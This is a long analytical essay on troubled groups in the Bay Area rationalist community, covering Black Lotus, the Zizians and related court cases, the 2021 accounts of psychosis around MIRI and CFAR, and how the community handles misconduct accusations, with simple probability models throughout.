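When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill asked several others what they thought, then sent one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If four followers each have an independent 25% chance of siding with him, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If only one does, the objector hears from that person and may never learn that the other three agreed with the objection.

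The camp also did some people good. One member had spent years in a dead-end job before Dill put him in charge of construction. He worked sixteen-hour days leading a team of a dozen and discovered that he was good at it. Another still cherished the time he spent at the camp while Dill was away.

In 2018 former partners publicly accused Dill of abuse, and CFAR barred him from its events. Brennan calls him an "alleged rapist", which refers to an accusation, not a court finding.

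### The Zizians

The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the Bay Area and became involved with the rationalists. Outsiders use the name for a loose set of vegan anarchists, many of them transgender and several with training in computer science. These people do not use the name themselves, and they deny that they belong to a group or have a leader. They believe that the two halves of the brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. Some practised "hemispheric sleep", in which one half supposedly sleeps while the other stays awake.

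LaSota turned against CFAR and MIRI, accusing them of discriminating against transgender women, among other things. In November 2019, LaSota and three others in robes and masks blocked access to a retreat north of San Francisco where CFAR was holding an event for former workshop participants. Police arrested all four. The protesters had been part of the rationalist scene but had little contact with it after the protest. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had joined the group was that they went silent online for several months and were then reported to be wanted for murder.

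#### The six deaths

Members of the group lived in vehicles on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California, and Lind was trying to collect unpaid rent. In November 2022 several of them allegedly attacked him, one with a sword. Lind shot one of the alleged attackers dead and survived. On New Year's Eve that year someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of an associate of LaSota, at their home in Pennsylvania.

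Lind was due to testify about the attack on him, but he was killed in January 2025 before he could do so. Days later, on 20 January, the Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Coventry, Vermont. Maland and a passenger in the car died in the shooting that followed. Most reports count six deaths in total, including two of the group's own associates. Ngo, a commentator hostile to the group, counts eight in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*.

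In February 2025 police in western Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, who were living in trucks on somebody else's land.

#### The court cases

| Defendant | Accusation | Position in the latest reports, to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ziz LaSota | Federal charge of having guns and ammunition while a fugitive | Pleads not guilty; acting as her own lawyer; no charge over any killing |
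| Michelle Zajko | First-degree murder of her parents, and conspiracy, in Pennsylvania; gun charges in Maryland | Denies the killings; in custody in Maryland when charged in June, with her transfer unsettled |
| Daniel Blank | Trespassing and weapons charges in Maryland | Out on bond since February; case suspended and restrictions lifted |
| Teresa Youngblut | Federal prosecution over Maland's death | Awaiting trial, with a possible death sentence; hearing set for 23 November |
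| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind, in California | Still an allegation when Brennan wrote in August 2025 |
| Others accused of the 2022 attack on Lind | Attempted murder, in California | Still accused, not convicted, when Ngo wrote in November |

LaSota's federal trial was delayed for months after her lawyer questioned whether she was mentally fit to stand trial. On 12 November a judge in Baltimore warned her that dismissing the lawyer would be a mistake, but she will represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). She said her detention conditions made it impossible to prepare properly. She faces up to 15 years in prison, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian summary of American press reports. Her former lawyer expected a sentence of only 15 to 21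 months, and she had already spent about 20 months in custody. Ngo also reported that Maryland suspended its own case against her in August.

LaSota also faced an earlier Pennsylvania charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths in 2023. She was released on reduced bail and missed her court dates, according to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged* (2026).

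Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko on 24 June 2026. They say that shell casings from her parents' house match some found behind her home in Vermont, and that a neighbour's recording caught someone saying "Mom" at the door. They also recovered a list of mistakes that she allegedly wrote afterwards, including leaving the casings behind. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group* reported that the district attorney admitted having no "smoking gun" and not knowing who had been with her. Zajko had already denied the killings in a handwritten letter in 2025. Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that she also faces gun-trafficking charges in Vermont.

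Youngblut was driving the car that Maland stopped. In July 2026 the defence told the court that there were reasons to doubt law enforcement officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reported that after 18 months the defence had received little of the government's evidence and feared that officers might delete material from their private phones. On 28 September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year and decided to supervise the exchange of evidence herself (Keays, 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

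### Whether beliefs caused the harm

Many academics who study abusive groups think that leaders control people through threats, lost sleep and isolation, and that the doctrine only justifies this afterwards. Most of Brennan's interviewees instead said the beliefs were the main cause, though isolation and bad relationships had made matters worse.

The Leverage case gives this some support, because researchers who sincerely believed in demons would act differently around people they thought were sending them. The Black Lotus case is less clear, because the cynical teaching also served Dill's interests and he might have behaved the same way with another doctrine.

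Brennan makes the strongest claim about the Zizians, attributing their violence to an unusual decision theory (a theory of how one should choose) that required them always to escalate when threatened. The reasoning is presumably that if people know you will fight back regardless of the consequences, they have less reason to threaten you, so being willing to fight should prevent most fights.

Suppose giving in to a threat costs y and fighting costs k, and that a reputation for always fighting prevents a share s of the threats. Each remaining threat costs k, so the policy is better than giving in only if:

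(1 − s)·k < y, or s > 1 − y/k

If a violent fight is 100 times as bad as losing a rent dispute, a reputation for fighting back has to prevent more than 99% of threats to do more good than harm. A landlord owed money or an officer making a traffic stop probably knows nothing about the other person's decision theory, so the rule prevents almost no threats and leads to a fight nearly every time.

The Zizians had argued for this theory for years before the violence, so they didn't invent it afterward as an excuse. Snyder, who allegedly killed Lind, seems to have known LaSota mainly through her blog, so she had little chance to deprive him of sleep or cut him off from friends, which counts against the academic account. But Brennan admits that anything said about the group's inner life is speculative. No court has yet established what happened in Coventry, and Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official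 version. Until someone establishes who escalated and how, nobody can be sure that a rule about escalation was the reason for the violence.

### Testing the link with outside work

Besides the groups' beliefs, Brennan blames a lack of practical work in the outside world and too much time spent discussing psychology and one another. A member of one troubled group remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that someone intended to betray their comrades.

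Beliefs about AI can lead people into such conversations. Someone who thinks humanity may soon die, and that only depression or poor concentration keeps them from helping to prevent it, can see ten hours of self-examination as part of that work. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that when everything seems momentous, a gunfight with the police can feel no more unusual than an argument about the dishes.

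Leverage offers the best comparison, because its research groups shared an employer, a theory and living arrangements. Groups with practical goals, such as the one that started the cryptocurrency Reserve, tended to be healthier than those that held long debugging sessions, and even insiders called the debugging groups more cult-like. But the practical groups may have started with more stable people, and a group may stop doing practical work because it is already falling apart.

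Benton House fits the pattern, and Mike Blume's recovery there shows that vulnerability alone does not decide the outcome. But Brennan based the explanation partly on Benton House, so the house can't also be an independent test of it.

Dragon Army was also largely inward-looking, but it ended without serious harm, perhaps because its residents had friends elsewhere and a claim on the house. Inward-looking groups seem to become dangerous mainly when people can't leave.

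Black Lotus is the clearest exception in the other direction. Its members successfully completed a demanding practical task, building in the desert, where everybody could see if a structure failed, but Dill allegedly still abused people. One man learned to manage a team through the building work, but nobody could use it to judge Dill's theory of human nature.

Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatised or short of money. Transgender people were especially common. Their families had often cut them off, and a group that accepted them could feel like their only safe place. Brennan thinks these vulnerabilities make people easier to mistreat and less able to leave.

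### Other explanations

Charismatic leadership explains much of what happened at Black Lotus, which was reportedly pleasant when Dill was away. It is a poor explanation for Leverage, where former members blamed no single person. LaSota clearly influenced others through her blog, but that is different from giving orders, and prosecutors have not charged her in any of the killings.

Mental illness probably contributed, but some Leverage researchers had crises during the debugging sessions, so illness may have been a result of being in the group as well as a reason for joining it. A lawyer's doubts about LaSota's fitness for trial concern whether she could take part in her defence in 2026. They don't show that the people around her were mentally ill years earlier.

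Bay Area culture is another possible cause. Intense exploration of the mind has a long history there, from the Esalen retreat centre to Circling, a practice in which people discuss how they feel about one another in the moment. If the region were the main cause, similar groups should be about as common among non-rationalists there and rarer among rationalists elsewhere. Leverage began in Brooklyn, but one group is weak evidence, and nobody has compared the rates.

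One interviewee doubted that the groups share a pattern. He did not count the Zizians among the groups of friends who shut themselves in a house with drugs and ideas, though Brennan was inclined to include them.

### How many such groups to expect

All these explanations assume that rationalists have produced unusually many harmful groups. But nobody has counted the harmful groups in other communities of similar size and age. Suppose a comparable subculture would produce λ such groups on average, independently of one another. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives the chance of seeing at least n:

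P(at least n) = 1 − e^(−λ)·(1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

| Average expected (λ) | Chance of at least three | Chance of at least six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% |
| 6 | 94% | 55% |

Six such groups would be extraordinary if one is normal, but only somewhat unusual if three are, in which case the three named groups would be unremarkable. The model also overstates how surprising several groups would be, because these groups drew on the same small circle and ideas, so one could make another more likely.

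The size of the community is uncertain too. Six groups is one for every 67 people if the community is the 400 or so at the Bay Area's core, and one for every 250 to 500 if it is the 1,500 to 3,000 who attend a round of meetups. Neither count includes everyone who has passed through since 2009.

Any count of abusive groups in other communities would probably be too low, because a church or hobby group could bully its members for five years without leaving a public record. Killings are less likely to be missed, since the police record them whoever commits them. Six deaths linked to one loose set of people is rare in any subculture, but they involve only one group, whose members had already broken with the community they came from.

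## The 2021 accounts of mental health crises around MIRI and CFAR

Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians all stood somewhat apart from the community's main institutions. In October 2021, days after Zoe Curzi described her time at Leverage, Jessica Taylor wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Aella had commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such harm, and Taylor wrote that this was definitely false.

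People then argued about why she and several others had become psychotic. A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations.

### Taylor's breakdown

Taylor finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford and chose MIRI in 2015 over a better-paid research job at Google. She enjoyed the work at first and considered some of it the best she had done. She left in June 2017 and had her breakdown three to four months later.

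Her crisis began with a psychedelic trip in Berkeley, part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once, which she later called overly ambitious. She then went three nights without sleep and started to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week, until her parents took her to an emergency room. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterwards.

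During the episode, Taylor believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with "demonic powers". She barely moved for days because she was afraid moving would hurt the people around her. She describes this as intense scrupulosity, a persistent and distressing fear of being morally at fault.

Taylor counted at least three other people in the immediate circle around MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it briefly. Separately, a man who had attended several CFAR events became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, took her car and went to jail. Taylor acknowledged that most people around the two organisations had no such crisis. She also thought MIRI and CFAR were harder to hold responsible than Leverage, because it was less clear who belonged to them.

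### How she thought MIRI contributed

In Taylor's account, the trouble began when people greatly shortened their AI timelines, their estimates of how soon AI would match or exceed human abilities. In early 2017, a few months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program had shown its strength at Go, a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to similar views.

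MIRI then became more secretive. Taylor said managers told researchers not to ask one another about their work, because answering might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were instead supposed to describe their projects to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and he would connect people working on similar things. This left Taylor with fewer colleagues who could tell her whether her fears were reasonable.

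Taylor doubted that AI would arrive so soon and wanted to write a blog post estimating when it would. Others discouraged her, arguing that open discussion among rationalists would make AI come sooner and so increase the danger. Someone in the community told her that disagreeing about timelines meant she thought she was better than Yudkowsky at reasoning about reasoning. She later added that Yudkowsky himself would reject this argument.

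After more than a year of considering whether a blog post could help destroy the world, she came to believe she could do so by manipulating other people with subtle mental movements. She saw this delusion as an extension of what her workplace had encouraged her to take seriously.

Taylor was then too afraid to talk about it. She felt guilty about criticising MIRI even mildly, and she worried people would call her crazy. She imagined a MIRI executive having her killed, though she thought this very unlikely. When she mentioned exposing MIRI's problems, an acquaintance suggested she talk to Chelsea Manning, who had gone to prison for leaking American military documents. Taylor thought Leverage had done better in one respect, because its members could openly discuss strange ideas about mental influence.

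Other people could confirm or deny the earlier parts of this account, such as the shorter timelines and the secrecy. Taylor's conclusion about her delusion is harder to check. Delusions often take their content from a person's surroundings, so a devout Christian may believe they are the devil, while an AI researcher may believe they have ended the world. The content shows what was on Taylor's mind, but it can't show that the job made her ill. The job could still have made her ill in other ways, such as by adding to her existing stress and isolation.

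### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who disclosed that he was biased as a psychiatrist, wrote in the discussion of *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that Taylor had left out the most important influence, her involvement in a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier. He said the circle saw ordinary society as thoroughly corrupt and tried to free people from it through difficult conversations and sometimes psychedelic drugs. According to Alexander, this had made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, and most or perhaps all of those who became psychotic had been involved with Vassar's circle or the Zizians. He also accused the circle of discouraging people from seeking treatment.

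Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some points. He did not think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose, and he noted that many of Vassar's associates had never become psychotic. He also defended MIRI, inferring that it had urged Taylor to see a doctor when she talked about demons and auras.

Alexander later updated the comment after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with it. They agreed that several related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, which included many transgender women, many mathematically minded people and some people whom Vassar had influenced. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others spread, which Vassar denied.

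Taylor pointed out a tension in Alexander's position. Rationalists were mocking Leverage's members for believing that people could plant harmful mental objects in one another, while some of the same commenters said Vassar had caused psychosis through conversation. Alexander agreed that this was awkward, but replied that anyone who believes cults exist has to accept that reasonable adults can sometimes fall under another person's influence.

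Another commenter suggested a more ordinary way Vassar's circle could have done harm. Its members talked so often about the evils of involuntary commitment that someone becoming psychotic might already distrust psychiatrists and any friend who wanted to call one. This could explain why a person got help late, though not why they became ill.

### What former colleagues disputed

A former MIRI researcher whose time there almost exactly matched Taylor's went through her claims one by one. The researcher rejected her comparison with Leverage but confirmed more of her claims than that rejection might suggest.

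| Taylor's description | Her colleague's recollection |
|---|---|
| Serious mental health problems were common around MIRI and CFAR | Agreed that they were significantly more common than in the general population |
| Leaders adopted shorter timelines and pressed others to agree | Agreed, but thought they sincerely believed it and had good reason to persuade their team |
| Researchers couldn't ask about one another's work | Remembered growing secrecy, but no ban on knowing roughly what others were doing |
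| People saw MIRI and Yudkowsky as uniquely important | Agreed, and recalled jokes about how much the odds of success would fall if a bus hit a particular researcher |
| The work distanced people from family and old friends | Had kept up with family and a dancing community |

The colleague thought MIRI and CFAR had unintentionally harmed people by presenting a strange and frightening worldview without enough safeguards. Several of the breakdowns seemed to involve scrupulosity about AI safety, so the colleague wanted leaders to change staff incentives as well as teach people about the problem.

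Accounts of CFAR conflicted more sharply. A pseudonymous commenter claimed that at least four people who had worked in some capacity with the CFAR and MIRI teams had become psychotic without having heard Vassar's views on society. The commenter also said psychedelic use was common among CFAR's leaders and that junior staff could hardly avoid "debugging" sessions, which Leverage also held.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018, was surprised by the first two claims and could not think of any close colleague who had become psychotic. He found other criticisms credible. Staff had to take part in Circling, and he boycotted the sessions for several months until he was told they were part of his job. Another employee, who worked there from 2016 to 2020, knew of no staff member who had become psychotic during or after their time at CFAR. This employee had deep conversations with CFAR's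 co-founder, Anna Salamon, about once every four months and could easily decline them.

These statements may be compatible. CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, but it used five or ten volunteers at a time for its workshops, month after month. An employee could have known of no cases among the staff even if there were four among the hundreds of people who had helped in some way.

Others wrote about their own distress. One woman said the main cause of her psychosis was "very casual drug use", for which Vassar had scolded her. She had also been hurt by people around the community who insisted that trans women were psychologically men, an idea she had accepted for a time. Years later, engaging with LessWrong still brought back fear.

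### "Occupational Infohazards"

Taylor answered Alexander in December 2021 with *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. Her first post had scored above 200 before Alexander's comment. By the time she wrote the second, the first post's score had fallen to 61 and his comment's had reached 382. Taylor concluded that readers thought he had discredited her. Yudkowsky was among those who said it was misleading to leave Vassar out of the first post.

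We can't tell from the scores how many people changed their minds, because a single vote can change a score by more than one point. The scores are also weak evidence about what made her ill, since few voters had known her in 2017.

Taylor denied that Vassar had started her drug use or her distrust. She had tried psychedelics before talking to him much, partly because of a friend who sometimes taught at CFAR events. The friend told her that CFAR could not legally recommend a particular drug, "but...", and she did not remember how the sentence ended. She already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully when she first discussed it with Vassar, and she found those conversations a relief.

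She also disputed the claim about treatment, because Vassar had been in contact with the friends who eventually decided to send her to hospital. In October 2017 he wrote to another man who had been psychotic, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message is good evidence that he did not regard her breakdown as a success, and it shows that he, too, thought there had been several cases.

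Other people's accounts partly supported Taylor. Two people who knew Vassar and had been psychotic said he was not the main cause. A third had repeatedly written "Vassar is God" and "Vassar is the Devil" in a notebook, but had rarely spoken to him and described many causes, including extreme physical and mental stress. Taylor had also heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without much contact with Vassar or Ziz LaSota. If she was right about them, Alexander's explanation can't account for every case.

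She added that her job at MIRI had included thinking about AI strategy, and that colleagues considered scenarios in which a future AI tortured vast numbers of people relevant to that work. She also recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI probably already existed, and encouraging her to work out how they fitted together. She found the assignment absurd and the claim terrifying if true. She tentatively guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had, though she thought the structure of the situation mattered more than any individual.

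#### The criticism of her second post

Soares replied in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the comment thread under the post, that many of Taylor's claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He said he had not meant that the tools for human-level AI were likely to exist already, and had not expected either himself or Taylor to produce a working design. Taylor had also written that he complained about Vassar distracting his employees, but Soares said he had been talking about someone else. She added his corrections to the post but maintained that her original understanding of the AI conversation had been reasonable.

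Sabien, who by then had a non-technical job at MIRI, objected that she had written 13,000 words without a clear thesis and presented her interpretations as facts. Another critic rejected her comparison between MIRI's secrecy and the way cults stop members talking, arguing that cults do this to keep victims from discovering that others suffer the same abuse, whereas MIRI had restricted talk about research and left its staff free to discuss their employer with each other.

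Taylor conceded that she had a motive to protect her friend Vassar, and that this had probably made her write more like a lawyer, but she denied that it made her conclusion wrong. She also said that MIRI had been good for her career and that she didn't regret choosing it over Google.

### Comparing the explanations

The workplace explanation is strongest on fear and isolation, because a colleague confirmed much of the background. It also fits the two former employees who had little to do with Vassar. But Taylor became psychotic months after leaving, when she no longer had to obey MIRI's secrecy rules. The delay weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because stress can last that long, especially when someone's friends still discuss the same fears.

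Of the possible causes, drugs and lack of sleep have the clearest timing. Taylor took a psychedelic, then lost three nights of sleep, then began to hallucinate. She had apparently used psychedelics before without this result, which suggests that something else made this trip more dangerous.

Vassar's influence is hard to measure. Taylor spoke to him for less than an hour in the week before she entered hospital. He suggested a medication for her sleep problems that she thought made the psychosis worse, though she considered the suggestion reasonable at the time. She also said he had given her the most helpful information of anyone during 2017, so his influence on her thinking went beyond that short conversation. One friend suspected that people already at risk were drawn to him, which may also explain why the cases cluster around him.

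Prior vulnerability could produce the same pattern at MIRI. The institute wanted people who could think for years about unusual and frightening ideas, and some of them may already have been more prone to psychosis when they arrived. They were also young, and psychotic disorders often begin in early adulthood.

The shares of harm explained by different causes need not add up to 100%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drug triples a person's risk, a stressful job doubles it, and both together multiply it by six. For someone exposed to both, removing the drug would cut the risk by two thirds, and removing the job would cut it by half. These shares add up to 117% because many of the cases need both causes. Alexander could therefore be right that less drug use would have prevented most of the cases, and Taylor could be right that a better workplace would have prevented many of the same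 ones.

To separate the causes, a researcher would need to know how many people at MIRI used psychedelics and stayed well, and how often people with similar habits elsewhere in the community became psychotic. The 2021 discussion included stories about people who became ill but almost no figures on the rest.

### How many cases to expect

The expected number of first psychotic episodes is the number of people (N) multiplied by the yearly rate (r) and the number of years (t):

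expected cases = N · r · t

In a 2019 review in The Lancet Public Health, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated about 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. In 2017 Gregory Simon and colleagues estimated about 86 per 100,000 for people aged 15 to 29 in several American health systems. The second figure is probably closer to the rate for young adults in Berkeley, so the table gives results for both.

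The population sizes are assumptions. For MIRI, the table counts Taylor and the two former employees she mentioned. For the wider groups, it counts Taylor, the three other people who entered institutions and the man who went to jail, as if all five had a first episode of psychosis.

| Population and period | Known cases | Expected cases | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 past and present MIRI staff, 2017–2021 | 3 | 0.07 to 0.22 | 0.005% to 0.14% |
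| 400 people in the Bay Area core, 2017–2019 | 5 | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.002% to 0.4% |
| 2,000 people with looser ties, 2017–2019 | 5 | 1.6 to 5.2 | 2% to 59% |

(The chances again use the Poisson distribution.)

With the smaller populations, the cases look far too numerous to be chance. With 2,000 people and the higher rate, there are about as many as one would expect. Nobody agreed in advance who belonged to the "social circle", so a critic of MIRI can draw the boundary tightly around the known cases, while a defender can include everyone who ever came to a workshop. The wider count is also probably too low, because Taylor could include only people she had heard about.

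Even the first row needs caution. Among a thousand workplaces of 50 young adults, chance alone would produce one or two with at least three cases in five years, and those are the ones people would write about. The three cases may not all have been first episodes, and Taylor had only heard about two of them. Still, her colleague's impression that problems were unusually common agrees with the arithmetic, so a raised rate at MIRI is more likely than not. A raised rate would not identify the cause, because drugs, stress and hiring vulnerable people would all raise it.

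Commenters in 2021 also compared the community with doctoral students. One recalled that 30 to 40% of students at top universities had diagnosed depression or anxiety. Another checked the research and found pooled estimates of 24% for symptoms of depression and 17% for anxiety, from questionnaires that tend to overstate depression about twofold. These figures suggest that the level of depression and anxiety around MIRI may not have been unusual. They aren't much evidence about psychosis, which is far rarer.

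MIRI and CFAR could produce a better estimate by sending an anonymous survey to everyone on their old staff and volunteer lists. They would have to follow up with people who didn't answer, because those who had a crisis might be especially keen or reluctant to reply.

### What MIRI and CFAR said and changed

Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* quotes a comment in which Salamon wrote that she had chosen what to say in a more manipulative way than she let on, though she had not said things she believed false. She also admitted withholding information to keep more control over people and CFAR's plans. She thought others went along with it partly because everyone got to feel important. She said CFAR was now taking more care not to speak for its staff or make them pretend to share one story about its work.

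CFAR also held a meeting to review what had gone wrong. One attendee said that all but one of those present had worked for CFAR in some sense, so CFAR probably got little input there from workshop guests. More recently, CFAR has tested techniques on outside volunteers, which gives staff less opportunity to spend months working on a colleague's mind.

Soares acknowledged Taylor's suffering and praised her research, but disputed her version of several conversations. He was reluctant to reply, because people might stop criticising former employers if the employers always answered back, and he asked her permission before commenting on her second post. LessWrong's moderators, also with her agreement, tried a new voting system on that post. Readers could vote separately on whether a comment was worth having and whether they agreed with it. The moderators hoped this would help, since discussions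 like hers tended to go badly under the old system.

Journalists later brought the story to a wider audience. In 2023 Bloomberg described Taylor's breakdown and said it was not an isolated incident, in a report quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023). Brennan interviewed Taylor for the 2025 article on troubled groups. Neither these journalists nor the critics of 2026 seem to have established how many people around MIRI became psychotic or how many were at risk.

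MIRI has since become much more open about its views. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. A researcher who doubts this can now dispute it in public without being told that the discussion is dangerous. But the belief is at least as frightening as it was in 2017, and someone prone to scrupulosity may still feel responsible for preventing the end of the world.

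## How the community judges and excludes people

Readers argued for months about who was responsible for the breakdowns around MIRI, and nobody had the authority to settle the question. Nobody has the authority to settle accusations of misconduct against members either. The community has no membership list or common employer, so nobody can exclude a person from all of it. A man who loses his job for harassing a colleague may still meet her at a party, because the host decides whom to invite.

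Police and courts can deal with only some of the harm. Manipulating a partner or discouraging an employee from seeing friends is often legal, and a sexual assault is hard to prove when only two people were present. A person who complains can also lose their friends, work and home.

In 2017 CEA announced that its chief executive, Will MacAskill, had proposed a central group to recommend how the effective altruism movement should handle problem cases. CEA decided that this might overstep its role and let a few groups or interests dominate the rest, so it set up a panel to advise only on CEA's decisions. Friends, hosts, writers, volunteers and organisations therefore continued to decide separately whom to exclude.

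### Private warnings and refused invitations

The simplest way to exclude someone is to warn others privately to avoid them. The accused usually never hears about the warning, so they can't correct any errors or make amends.

Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, used to decide who could visit Lightcone's shared offices in Berkeley. He read applicants' writing and asked people he trusted about them. In early 2023 Kat Woods and Drew Spartz of Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, asked to come for a week. The referees Woods had named were positive, but someone else said that former employees felt taken advantage of and were afraid to come forward. Pace let the two come and told Woods about the concern. He thought people could easily abuse a system that banned visitors over vague, anonymous reports, as he explained in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023).

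On the first day of the visit, a second person warned Pace. He drafted a paragraph for the offices' chat channel so that others would at least know of the reports, but the person who had warned him asked him not to post it because the former employees feared reprisals. The people who most needed the warning, such as someone considering a job at Nonlinear, would not have heard it.

Newcomers are the most likely to miss a private warning. For example, if one member in ten had heard a warning and would pass it on, someone with twenty friends in the community would have an 88% chance of hearing it (1 − 0.9²⁰), while a newcomer with two friends would have a 19% chance.

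A host can also exclude someone by not inviting them. Few people expect a host to justify the guest list for a party at home, and the person left out may not notice. But other hosts can still invite that person. Some staff at CFAR found Brent Dill, who led the Black Lotus camp at Burning Man, manipulative or unethical, and they kept him out of some events. He still attended others because CFAR had no consistent policy.

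### Public accusations

A public post reaches newcomers and strangers, and the accused can read it and reply. But the reply usually comes after people have formed an opinion, and the names of both people may appear in search results for years. The writer also has to face the accused person's friends and possibly a libel suit.

mingyuan, who used to coordinate the meetups of Scott Alexander's readers, argued in *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts* (2026) that people in these disputes rarely disagree about what happened. They argue about the character of the accused and of the accuser, and then about how much the accusation matters in view of both. In one of her examples, a dozen people complained about an organiser, and his defenders replied that he was an irreplaceable pillar of the community.

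When the community judges someone's whole character, the accused gets defensive, and accusers may exaggerate because they expect the plain truth to be too weak to condemn the person. Others say nothing because they don't want to ruin someone's life over something bad but not catastrophic. One reader thought of about six nearby disputes and agreed that none had depended on what physically happened. The reader added that people can reasonably ask what someone intended, which is different from listing their good deeds.

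### Brent Dill and CFAR's disputes council

CFAR tried to replace informal judgements with a panel, the Alumni Community Disputes Council. In 2017 it appointed three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to hear disputes and recommend who could attend its events.

In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's told the council that he had abused them. In April the council recommended against banning him. It left the allegations out of its report to protect privacy, so CFAR's leaders accepted the recommendation without knowing that the case concerned abuse. CFAR later wrote that the report repeated Dill's usual stories about himself almost word for word and read largely "like a pro-Brent press release".

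Three posts accusing Dill appeared on Medium that September. The council then made matters worse by sending an email defending its work. It named the person who had complained in confidence and claimed that the posts contained nothing new, although most of the content of the second and third had not been in the complaint. It also seemed to treat its advice about CFAR's events as a verdict on Dill and his accusers.

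Two days after that email, CFAR disbanded the council, apologised and banned Dill until a better process could review the recommendation. It said the ban was a precaution that would suit any allegation of this kind, "proven or not".

A simple calculation shows why an organiser can exclude someone without deciding that they are guilty. Let p be the probability that a person is dangerous, H the harm if the organiser admits a dangerous person, and B the harm of excluding an innocent one. Exclusion does less harm on average when:

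p·H > (1 − p)·B, or p > B / (B + H)

If missing some workshops is a twentieth as bad as the harm a dangerous guest would do, the threshold for excluding someone is about a 5% chance that they are dangerous. A public declaration of guilt does much more damage to an innocent person, and if that damage equals the harm from a dangerous guest, the threshold is 50%. The council confused these two decisions when it presented a recommendation about attendance as something close to an acquittal.

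#### What CFAR said it got wrong

In 2019 CFAR published a detailed account of its mistakes. Its leaders now considered the allegations against Dill credible and believed that Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. This was CFAR's own judgement rather than a court finding. According to a LessWrong moderator, Dill claimed to be neither guilty nor innocent and withdrew from the community.

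CFAR most regretted letting Dill help at a 2017 programme for high school students. He persuaded an employee to ask the camp director for permission, then invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man. Other staff intervened, though the student had already decided not to go. The student did not feel harmed, and CFAR knew of no harm to the other students. It stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes, but after his former partner complained, he still came to at least two parties held after workshops.

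CFAR also admitted that nobody had searched for Dill's earlier writing, which might have revealed that several other communities had thrown him out. It had given the council too few resources and had not made sure that the volunteers learned how to investigate abuse, so the council had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. This mattered because a complaint that looks like a bad breakup on its own can suggest a pattern when other partners give similar accounts.

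Some of CFAR's staff were friends with Dill, who had told several of them that he wanted to take control of the organisation. They had taken this as an offer of help. CFAR concluded that it needed procedures that would work even when someone was manipulating the people who ran them, and it made invitations easier for staff to veto.

CFAR feared that the council's favourable finding had made people trust Dill more. Suppose a weak panel clears 90% of innocent people and 50% of guilty ones. If the chance that someone was guilty was 30% beforehand, it is still about 19% after the panel clears them. But people who hear that a panel "looked into it" may treat the question as closed. Crossman, the meetup coordinator, has seen people cite even mixed rulings as support for themselves.

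#### The LessWrong ban

Several other groups investigated Dill and generally decided that he was not welcome. None published its findings, mainly for fear of legal liability, according to *ialdabaoth is banned* (2019), the post announcing his ban from LessWrong, where his username was ialdabaoth. Volunteers who publish such conclusions lack the protection from libel suits that judges and jurors have for their verdicts.

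LessWrong banned Dill in December 2019, 15 months after the Medium posts. The moderator said the ban was for manipulative argument and declined to rule on the other allegations. About six months earlier, Dill had asked whether he was banned, and the team had told him it had not yet decided.

Critics doubted the stated reason. One pointed out that few people had objected to Dill's way of arguing until others accused him of abuse, and thought the moderators should admit that they didn't want him there. A team member said they probably would not have banned him for either his arguments or the accusations alone.

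The moderator wanted the community to have an "immune system" that could act before anyone became a victim. He argued that many people had privately distrusted Dill but did not know that others did too, partly because some rationalists are bad at gossip or avoid it on principle. A critic replied that leaders could use such a system to silence rivals by calling them bad thinkers. The critic thought the accusers' detailed public posts had been far more useful, since readers could judge them as they would testimony in court. Another commenter, who had to decide whom to welcome in Berlin, had found links to the accusations more helpful than the moderators' announcement.

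### The panel at REACH

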